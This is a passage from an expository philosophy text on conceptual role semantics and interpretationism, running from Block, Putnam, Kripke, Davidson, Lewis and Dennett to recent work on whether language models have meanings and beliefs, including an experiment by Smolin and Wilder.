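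Block describes how a symbol in the brain might come to mean "if ... then" in a similar way. Suppose a brain contains the internal sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. Adding FELIX IS A CAT tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL, and adding FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT. The question whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT. We could in principle describe all these causal tendencies without words such as "means" or "refers".

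Inferential role fixes the meanings of other logical words, such as "or", less precisely. People infer "P or Q" from P, and also from Q, but no rule lets them infer either part from "P or Q" alone. Carnap showed in the 1940s that the usual rules therefore permit interpretations on which "P or Q" is true although neither part is.

Some sets of rules give a word no meaning. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with one rule that allows inferring "A tonk B" from A and another that allows inferring B from "A tonk B". Anyone who followed both rules could infer any statement from any other. A role theorist can reply that a role gives a symbol content only if some interpretation makes its rules preserve truth, and no interpretation does this for "tonk".

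Timothy Williamson raises a different objection, that people can apparently understand "and" without accepting the standard inferences, as some logicians with unorthodox theories do. Chalmers suspects that these logicians still make the inferences in everyday thinking. And since he claims only that the right dispositions are sufficient for understanding, a counterexample would have to be someone who has them but does not understand "and".

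### One circuit, two logical operations

An electronic device might have two inputs and one output, with the output voltage high if both inputs are high and low otherwise. The last two columns of the table interpret the voltages in opposite ways, with T for true and F for false.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | T, T → T | F, F → F |
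| High | Low | Low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| Low | High | Low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| Low | Low | Low | F, F → F | T, T → T |

The device computes "and" if high means true, and "or" (allowing both parts to be true) if high means false. Every voltage has the same causal role in both cases, but its content differs. Block gives a version of this example in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, and Fresco, Copeland and Wolf trace the idea back to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950 in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*. They add that some devices don't have this ambiguity. A "not" gate turns high into low and low into high, so it computes "not" on either interpretation.

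The same problem affects the rules for "and". Suppose we interpreted the state called "accepting" a sentence as *rejecting* it. The first rule would then say that rejecting P and rejecting Q lead to rejecting the compound sentence, and the other two would say that rejecting the compound leads to rejecting each part, which are good rules for "or". The rules therefore pick out "and" only if we already know which state is acceptance. A role theorist can answer that people act on what they accept. A hungry person who accepts that there is bread in the kitchen goes there, while one who rejects it looks elsewhere. The role that fixes the meaning of "and" must therefore include action as well as inference.

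Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* uses a similar gate to argue that even the computation depends on content. The gate's output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. Engineers connect it to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grip. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. Pressure on either side is then enough to move it, and we naturally say that the gate computes "or". In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. Moving it then takes pressure on both sides, and we say that the gate computes "and". Shagrir attributes this difference to the voltages representing different things in the two arrangements.

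Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir was discussing, replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that once we know how the gate responds to the voltages it receives, nothing remains for content to settle. She is right that we can describe the wiring without semantic terms. But in the first arrangement, the arm stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right, so we could also say that the gate computes "and" over absences of pressure. We prefer "or" because we assume that the arm is there to move. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2025) appeals to the functions that a device serves in its wider surroundings, and argues that these need not amount to content. If that is correct, the gate's causal role and its function can together select an interpretation when its causal role alone cannot.

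### Permutations

Hilary Putnam showed that a similar switch is possible for a whole language. Suppose that a thinker has the mental symbols TOM, which we would normally take to refer to a certain cat, and CAT. Now pair Tom with the Eiffel Tower, and reinterpret the symbols as follows:

- TOM refers to the Eiffel Tower, and EIFFEL TOWER refers to Tom.
- CAT applies to the Eiffel Tower and to every cat except Tom.
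- IRON applies to Tom and to every iron thing except the Eiffel Tower.

If we reinterpret every other symbol in the same way, TOM IS A CAT is still true and TOM IS IRON is still false. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so every inference that preserved truth before still does. We could shuffle all the objects in the world this way. Inferential role therefore does not determine whether CAT applies to cats or to some other collection of things.

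When the thinker sees Tom and accepts THAT IS A CAT, the sentence is still true on the strange interpretation, where THAT refers to the Eiffel Tower on this occasion. Perception alone therefore does not rule the interpretation out. To exclude it, we need a reason to say that THAT refers to the animal in front of the thinker. The obvious reason is that the animal is causing the perception, but a theory whose roles include nothing outside the thinker's body cannot use this reason.

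Chalmers thinks the argument defeats any attempt to explain all content by inference. He proposes a two-tier theory. The first tier contains a limited stock of basic contents, including those of perception, which do not come from inference. The second contains all other concepts, and inferences from the basic contents determine what they apply to. In a discussion of Robert Williams's similar theory, Chalmers argues that fixed basic contents are enough to solve permutation problems. Suppose experience already represents a furry animal *there*, and the thinker infers CAT THERE. The inference leads to a falsehood if CAT is interpreted as applying to the Eiffel Tower instead of Tom. The solution works, but it needs another theory to explain the first tier.

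### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke drew another argument from his reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and define a function called *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke imagines a person whose every past use of the word "plus" fits both addition and "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person is now asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. If "plus" had always meant quus, the correct answer would be 5, so Kripke asks what fact makes 125 correct.

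A role theorist will point out that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, and that unexercised dispositions are part of a role. Kripke replies that people's dispositions are finite, while addition applies to all numbers, including those too long for anyone to take in before dying. He adds that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If "plus" means whatever function matches a person's dispositions, then someone who regularly forgets to carry is computing some other function correctly. This is the same disjunction problem that arose with dogs seen in fog.

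Chalmers replies that we can define addition in terms of *successor*, the relation between each whole number and the next. Two rules are enough:

*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + (the successor of *y*) = the successor of (*x* + *y*).

Quus breaks the second rule. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule would make 56 quus 57 equal to 113, but by definition it is 5. If a thinker has the concept of a successor and accepts both rules, "plus" cannot mean quus for them.

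But someone could ask whether the thinker means successor or a deviant relation that matches it only up to a certain number. Chalmers places successor in the first tier, among the basic concepts. This is progress because it reduces a problem about all arithmetic to one about a single relation, but a finite set of dispositions still cannot explain how that relation extends to every number.

### Twin Earth

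Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different substance, XYZ. An Earthling and her twin there, who are exact duplicates if we ignore the water in human bodies, both say "water". Their internal states play the same roles, but the Earthling's word refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in the head does not determine what a word refers to.

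Block accepts this conclusion but thinks the twins share something important. Suppose Block's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, and the same happens to his twin. Each thinks "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jumps in. The same thought process seems to explain both jumps, although one man was thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

He also imagines a tour bus on which half the passengers are from Earth and half from Twin Earth. Only the Earthlings believe that water is wet, because the Twin Earthlings have no thoughts about water. But the two groups need not differ in their genes or in anything that has ever affected their senses. A psychologist who counted this difference in belief as psychological would have to attribute it to a factor that makes no difference to anyone's brain. Psychology therefore has a use for narrow content, which duplicates share, even if ordinary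 talk about belief also depends on wide content.

#### Two factors

Block's own theory gives meaning two components. The inner one is a symbol's conceptual role within the body, which constitutes narrow content. The outer one is the symbol's relation to things in the world, perhaps as described by a causal theory of reference. Conceptual role alone therefore determines only a rule that gives H₂O as the referent of "water" on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

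Fodor made a joke about purely internal accounts of meaning. Suppose the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were a procedure for finding out whether a certain book in the New York Public Library contains the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo". Then the question would not be about Napoleon. Block can answer that the procedure belongs to the inner component of meaning, and that the outer component makes the question about Napoleon.

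Fodor and Ernest Lepore later asked what ensures that the two components match. If they are separate, a sentence might have the inferential role of "4 is prime" but be true if and only if water is wet. Block had already suggested that the components are connected because a word's role determines *how* it refers. Kripke had imagined that Moses was really an Egyptian fig merchant who did none of the things the Bible describes. Most people judge that Moses would still have existed in that case. Block thinks this judgement reflects how we use names and shows that a name refers to the person at the start of a causal chain. This is plausible for names and for words such as "water", but Block does not show that the same method would rule out every mismatch.

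#### Roles that reach into the world

Gilbert Harman instead includes the outside world in the role itself. On his view, something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. In a passage in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he extends these roles to things in the past and future. The twins' words then have different roles, because one woman has been drinking H₂O and the other XYZ. Harman can therefore keep the full claim that role determines content.

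Block calls such roles *long-armed* and asks how far they must reach. Suppose that an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." The message is false, but the liquid now causing her perceptions is XYZ, so Harman must say that the role of "water" depends on what she *normally* encounters. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, so Harman also includes the role of "elm" in the minds of experts. A person who overhears a conversation about Aristotle, and misunderstands most of it, can still refer to Aristotle, so the role of the name must stretch back more than two thousand years.

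Block suspects that the parts of these roles outside the body amount to an ordinary theory of reference. If so, dividing the roles at the skin would produce the two components of Block's own theory, and his dispute with Harman would be only about words. The objection does not refute Harman, but his theory now has to explain which outside causes count and what makes a context normal, which were the hardest problems for causal theories.

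#### Narrow content with truth conditions

Chalmers agrees with Block that the twins share narrow content, but thinks this content has its own truth conditions. Suppose the Earthling receives a full description of a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is XYZ. If she supposes that the description is true of her own world, she should conclude that water is XYZ. From a description of our world, she should conclude that water is H₂O. The pattern of such conclusions gives "water" what Chalmers calls a *primary intension*, a function from each way the world might turn out to be to what the word would then refer to. Roughly, it picks out the most common clear, drinkable liquid. The twins share this function, but their words refer to different liquids because their surroundings differ.

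Nobody could read a complete description of a world, but much simpler inferences might fix most of the function. In Chalmers's example, people infer that someone does not know a thing if it is false or if the person does not believe it. They infer that the person does know it if it is true and the person believes it with good reason, but they withdraw this conclusion on learning that the reason depended on a false assumption. Rules like these, some of which override others, can classify most cases without a definition of knowledge.

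Chalmers claims more for functional role than Block does, because he thinks it determines truth conditions for most concepts. But he has to assume the basic concepts used in the descriptions. He admits that this is far from a complete physical explanation of aboutness, and doubts that one is possible.

### Which inferences matter?

If every inference contributes to content, two people have different concepts of a tiger when only one of them infers from TIGER to DANGEROUS. Ciecierski and Grabarczyk point out that every speaker then has a private meaning for each word, since no two people are likely to have all the same beliefs. One person's concepts would also change over time. Someone who learns that tigers can swim will make new inferences, and so will no longer have the concept that the discovery was supposed to be about.

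Fodor and Lepore presented this as a dilemma. If all inferences contribute to a concept's content, no two thinkers share a concept, and psychologists can hardly generalise about people who believe that tigers are dangerous. If only some do, the theorist must say which. The traditional answer is those that hold by virtue of meaning, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But W. V. Quine had argued that there is no principled way to separate truths of meaning from well-established truths of fact. The answer is also circular, because it uses meaning to pick out the inferences that are supposed to explain meaning.

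Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* accepts that the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system. Block also doubts that there is a privileged set of inferences, but thinks people can have *similar* concepts without having identical ones. He compares this to decision theory, which avoided several paradoxes by replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Two people's concepts of a tiger might then be similar enough for the same psychological explanation to apply to both people.

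Fodor and Lepore objected that we cannot measure this similarity without already having some shared concepts. Saying that two TIGER symbols are similar because both lead to DANGEROUS assumes that DANGEROUS means the same in both heads. If its meaning is only similar, we have to compare what DANGEROUS leads to in each head, and so on. This regress is a serious problem if roles consist entirely of links between concepts, but less so if they include perception and action, because we can check whether two people respond to the same animals, and run from them, without first comparing their concepts.

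Chalmers argues that only privileged inferences, those a thinker could justify without evidence from experience, contribute to narrow content. These include the inference from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED but not the one from BACHELOR to UNTIDY. He looks for psychological signs of these inferences so that his account doesn't presuppose meaning. One sign, proposed by Christopher Peacocke, is that thinkers find the inferences compelling without basing them on anything else. Other signs might be that people never give them up or that they have a distinctive feel. Chalmers concedes that some inferences based on experience could have all of these features. He regards this as the most serious objection to his theory and is "far from entirely confident" that it has an answer.

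Block adds that there may be too few privileged inferences to distinguish "cat" from "dog" once we leave out facts such as cats' ability to purr. Chalmers's two tiers help, because the privileged inferences can start from how cats look and sound. But this doesn't cover people whose experience of cats has been very different, such as someone who has always been blind.

Shared reference may be enough for everyday communication. Two people who both refer to tigers can disagree about whether tigers are dangerous even if their concepts play rather different roles. Two-factor theories can therefore accept a good deal of variation in role. The drawback is that two people may rarely have exactly the same narrow content, which was supposed to explain why people with the same thought act alike.

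### Conceptual role in language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably have some meanings because their internal states have conceptual roles. They claim that reference does not determine meaning, in reply to critics who held that a model trained only on text can have no meanings because it has no contact with what words refer to. For example, "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine is possible. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered that a stamp could be a barcode, a radio tag inside the envelope or, among intelligent ants, a scent. They understand it by knowing how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, most people understand *f* = *ma* as a relation among force, mass and acceleration, but could say little about what any of the three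 ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has acquired part of the role of "stamp" if it assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters so that the post will deliver them. They think that text can teach such roles because human thinking produced it, just as the Moon's movements can teach us about gravity because gravity produced them. Their evidence includes word vectors that capture scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. They do not claim that models' concepts are exactly like human ones. They treat reference as one optional part of a role, and expect that perception and action would make a model's concepts richer.

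They also argue that we can tell what a system means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data. Their example is that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. But the gate problem arises here too. If we exchange TRUE and FALSE, the symbol that played the role of AND plays the role of OR, and the relations among the three symbols are unchanged. To decide between the two readings, we need to know which sentences the model treats as true, for example by asserting them or relying on them when it solves a problem.

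In 2025, Chalmers classed Piantadosi and Hill with the inferentialists and noted the general difficulty that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. This difficulty counts most against Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that someone with the right relationships between concepts can work out what the concepts refer to, because Putnam's permutations preserve all those relationships but change the referents. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and claim only that models have the inner component of meaning in a two-factor theory. That would still contradict the view that models have no meaning at all, but it would not show that a model's word "stamp" refers to stamps.

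Block's conceptual roles consist of causes and effects in reasoning and decision, and the relations in a model may not be of this kind. Two words can have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, as "hot" and "cold" often do. Similarity alone therefore cannot establish that a model's states play such roles in inference, but intervening on those states can test whether they do.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that any apparent understanding in a language model derives from people. In their formal framework, a person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of symbols, and a person interprets the string as a claim about the world. They argue that the model has access to the world only through text that human experience has already given meaning, and conclude that models avoid the problem of connecting symbols to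 the world without solving it.

Their argument is a good reason to deny that a text-trained model has first-hand contact with stamps, but it is less effective against an appeal to conceptual role. The framework deliberately leaves out the model's statistical workings and assigns meaning only when a person reads the output, so it cannot show that the model's intermediate states lack roles of their own. Learning a concept from other people's words also doesn't make it empty, since almost everyone acquires the concept of a quark that way.

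The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Piantadosi and Hill's argument as one of three replies to scepticism about meaning in language models. Another reply is that models inherit reference from the human community whose words they learned, much as people today can refer to Aristotle. If that is right, this inheritance would supply the outer component that conceptual role leaves out.

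## Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a creature has whichever beliefs and desires, taken together, would make the best sense of its behaviour. They start with the whole creature, whereas functional role theorists start with a single internal state and ask what it does. Nobody has to work out the interpretation for the beliefs to exist, just as a sum has a right answer even if nobody adds it up.

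### From translation to interpretation

The approach grew out of a thought experiment that W. V. Quine published in 1960. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's translator, who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "Look, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker agrees. Quine allows only such behaviour as evidence. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so "Look, an undetached rabbit part" fits the speaker's answers equally well.

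The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation correct. He thought translators choose "rabbit" only because it makes communication smoother. Sceptics about content have taken his conclusion further.

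Donald Davidson adapted the experiment in the 1970s. His interpreter wants to know what the speaker believes as well as what her words mean, and starts from evidence about which sentences she holds true and when. If she holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby, she does so partly because of what the sentence means and partly because of what she believes about the weather. She might mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is snowing and be wrong every time. Davidson therefore argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together.

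The interpreter does this by following a *principle of charity*, under which he makes the speaker as intelligible as possible by treating her as a rational person whose beliefs mostly resemble his own. He can see that it is raining, so he assumes that she believes it too, and takes "Es regnet" to be true if and only if it is raining. He then checks this against other occasions and sentences, and builds a theory that derives the truth condition of every sentence from a finite set of rules about words. For Davidson, the speaker believes that it is raining if she is assigned that belief by the theory that best fits what she holds true and makes her most intelligible.

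### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines starting with far more evidence about a man called Karl. The task is to start from "the facts about Karl as a physical system" and "solve for the rest". These facts cover every particle in Karl's body, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. The rest consists of his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's can also use what happens inside Karl's head. Lewis is not describing a practical investigation. He wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he proposes six principles:

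- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards, given his evidence and upbringing.
- **Rationalisation:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects others to do the same.
- **Generativity:** Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
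- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to use the first two principles to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before turning to his language. He thinks Davidson's method relies too heavily on speech. Lewis's order also makes the approach easier to apply to animals, which may have beliefs but have no sentences to interpret.

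Lewis hopes to state the rationalisation principle in terms of decision theory, so that Karl does whatever has the highest expected value given his own beliefs and desires. Suppose that Anna takes an umbrella whenever *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is her degree of belief that it will rain, *h* is how much she would mind getting wet and *c* is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. If *c* is 1, her taking it fits both a *p* of 0.2 with an *h* of 10 and a *p* of 0.5 with an *h* of 4, since the product is 2 in each case. If she has just heard a reliable forecast of a 50% chance of rain, the principle of charity supports the second interpretation, because she ought to believe to that degree that it will rain.

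In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revises his account of what makes an attribution true. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain physical state stores a given number in register 17. If the state lacks its usual effects in one faulty calculator, we still say that the number is in the register, because the state typically stores that number in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl believes that he is a fool if he is in a state to which the best scheme of interpretation for his *kind* assigns that belief. This scheme is the one that best satisfies the principles across individuals and times, even if it fits Karl himself badly.

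### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act in a way that would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

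According to Dennett, a system believes that *p* if two conditions hold:

1. The intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great quantity.
2. The belief that *p* appears in the most predictive interpretation of it.

Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs on this view, even though we could correctly predict that it will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He argues that we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to suit, so the stance gives us no new predictions.

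A harder objection is that people have beliefs only relative to observers who have no better way to predict their behaviour. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they did not recognize some of these movements as ways of ordering shares. The broker could order 500 shares in General Motors in countless physically different ways, with nearly the same effect on the market. Dennett therefore holds that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

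Dennett put this less firmly in a 1987 summary, quoted in Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. There he described an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although we cannot manage without talking about them. The 1981 position is stronger for anyone who wants beliefs to explain behaviour.

### Perception first

Robert Williams has more recently proposed a theory that, as Chalmers summarises it, uses teleosemantics for perception and interpretation for thought. On this view, what a perceptual state represents depends on its biological function. A person has a belief if the best interpretation of that person, given what their perceptual states represent, includes that belief.

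Under the principle of charity, an interpreter credits people with the beliefs their evidence supports, but the principle doesn't specify what their evidence is. Combining interpretationism with the view that function fixes the content of perception fills this gap, because the interpreter can't then reinterpret a person's evidence and beliefs together in some bizarre way. The combined theory also relies less on natural selection, since it doesn't require any ancestor to have had thoughts about democracy. But it still faces the dispute over whether a frog's perceptual state represents food or a small dark moving thing.

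### Rival interpretations

Davidson accepted that different interpretations can fit a speaker equally well. As in Putnam's permutation argument, "Rome" could refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if the references of all other words shifted to match. Davidson compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit for measuring temperature, and concluded that having this choice does not make meaning any less real.

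The comparison with temperature scales is less reassuring in another of Davidson's cases, in which a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may correctly believe that they are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may use "blue" in the normal way and be wrong about their color. Davidson thinks that nothing decides between these interpretations, provided the interpreter sticks to one. But the choice between them changes whether she counts as mistaken about emeralds, whereas changing the temperature scale never changes whether a patient has a fever.

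Lewis distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. He accepts that several interpretations may be equally good compromises when none satisfies every principle, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He does not accept that two conflicting sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy the principles *perfectly*. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it.

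Dennett allows that two interpretations may be about equally good and better than the rest, and says that there is then no further fact about which is right. He expects this to matter very little for people, because fewer interpretations fit a more complex system. The states of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. As we add eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest supplier, fewer and fewer other environments would suit it, and it becomes harder to interpret its states as about anything but the temperature of the room.

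The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies the problem to *thought logging*, Chalmers's proposal for a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no unique sequence of attitudes for the log to recover, and its contents will depend on its designer's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints.

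Lewis's 1983 postscripts suggest a less drastic response, which is to count only the attitudes on which the best schemes agree when they conflict. A log could record only those attitudes and leave the rest blank. This would work well if the schemes disagreed only over cases like "Rome", but would be much less useful if they disagreed about an AI system's goals. They could disagree about goals because, as in the case of Anna's umbrella, a change in what we take someone to believe can make up for a change in what we take them to want.

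### A giant lookup table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a system can be disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it without being intelligent. He imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. After each message from a judge, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as well as a person does, but it only looks up its replies, and all the intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He does not require the process to resemble ours, and he would count Martians with very different psychological mechanisms as intelligent.

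The argument is a problem for any interpretationist who looks only at behaviour. The best way to predict the machine's replies would be to attribute beliefs to it, so it meets Dennett's conditions for having them.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, final entries, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argues that the number of situations people can handle grows so quickly that the brain must represent things in some compact and general way. Anything real that behaves like a person must therefore have a rich internal organisation. This makes behaviour good evidence of belief, but it does not answer Block, who asks what we should say about the machine if it did exist.

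Lewis can give a better answer, because he thinks a scheme of interpretation should identify each attitude with a physical state or part of one. The machine's only relevant state is its current place in the table. Two conversations that both suggest it believes there is bread in the kitchen put it at different places in the table, and those places need not share anything that could count as the belief. The drawback is that this answer relies on facts about internal structure, so belief no longer depends only on how well an interpretation fits behaviour.

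### Does charity assume too much?

People contradict themselves, deceive themselves and make simple mistakes in reasoning, so a principle that interprets them as being as rational as possible could misdescribe them. Dennett starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, and then lowers the standard as the case requires. Lewis builds error into the principle, because he thinks we should attribute to the person being interpreted the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training.

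Interpretationists also argue that most beliefs are too ordinary to be false. In Dennett's example, even if the philosopher Democritus had an entirely false theory of physics, he would still have had a vast number of true beliefs about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

McGinn argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson's principle of charity were true, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world would not arise. Since they plainly do, he rejects the principle. This objection is strongest against versions of the principle that guarantee mostly true beliefs. Lewis's version requires only that beliefs fit the believer's evidence, so someone with thoroughly misleading evidence could have mostly false beliefs.

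Some cases of irrationality, such as self-deception, remain difficult for interpretationism. Dennett says that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A realist, who thinks that beliefs are definite internal states, will say that there is a fact and that the interpretation has missed it. Dennett's answer is plausible for self-deception, because self-deceived people often cannot say what they believe.

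### Interpreting language models

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated the view for language models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). By their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Unlike Dennett, they do not require the interpretation to be the most predictive one, so two conflicting hypotheses could both satisfy the definition.

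Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being conscious. Whether a language model has them is then largely an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment to help answer it.

#### The experiment

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

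Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the answer was, either as a number, as a range or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
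- Screen or not, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or refuse a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

These should all lead to the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain from the bet is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt *j*, their equation is

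logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(*z*), with βⱼ greater than 0.

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model chose to act, and logit(*x*) is log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], the logarithm of the odds. The log odds that the model acts rise linearly with the log odds of its belief. αⱼ reflects how ready the model is to act on that prompt, and βⱼ how sharply its decision depends on *z*. Suppose that βⱼ is 2 and that the model is equally likely to act or not when *z* is 0.2. If *z* rises to 1/3, the odds of disease double from 1:4 to 1:2. The odds of acting are then multiplied by 2², from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model acts 80% of the time.

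The researchers estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For each held-out case, they then inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. If the model had no stable view of the case, its answers to some prompts would poorly predict its answers to others.

#### What they found

For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers (R²). Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

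Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting answers to kinds of prompt not used in the fitting. They replaced the separate values of α and β with a shared pair and put the threshold that each prompt implies, such as 20%, into the equation. They fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 on these decisions and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the presentation and the domain were new.

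Less capable models did considerably worse on every test, and their performance fell further when the setting changed. Their decisions also depended on wording, with many needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. Asking the best models for a probability recovered more than 90% of the full method's predictive performance, but weak models' answers to the same question predicted their decisions much less well.

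In the last experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether the belief belongs to the model in general or to a particular run of it. They used 30 cases per domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning, then asked it for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage also predicted decisions made after another, but usually less well than they predicted decisions made after the same passage. Runs of the same model thus tend to share beliefs about a case, but a run's beliefs can change as it reasons.

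#### What a realist can deny

These results are good evidence that the most capable models have degrees of belief, as Goldstein and Lederman define them, about the questions they faced. The successful predictions in new settings also answer the worry about the lectern, because the researchers could not have chosen each belief to fit an answer they already knew. The evidence for desires is much weaker, since most of the decision prompts specified what the model should aim for. The evidence also comes from single decisions about yes-or-no questions, whereas Dennett asks for success across a great deal of behaviour.

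Some indeterminacy also remains, because the equation for decisions would fit equally well if we stretched or shifted the scale of logit(*z*) and adjusted α and β to compensate. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model reports is, on average, its degree of belief. The assumption is reasonable for the strongest models, whose decisions match their reports, but for weaker ones it is partly a choice about how to interpret them.

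A realist can accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Each of the 16 prompts was a separate query that contained the whole case and asked the model to reason before answering. The model could have worked out a new estimate each time, so its consistent answers do not show that any lasting state produced them. A hospital calculator that computed a patient's risk by formula and compared it with a threshold would also be perfectly consistent, as would a suitable lookup table. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator handles only one kind of question, but that does not rule out the lookup table.

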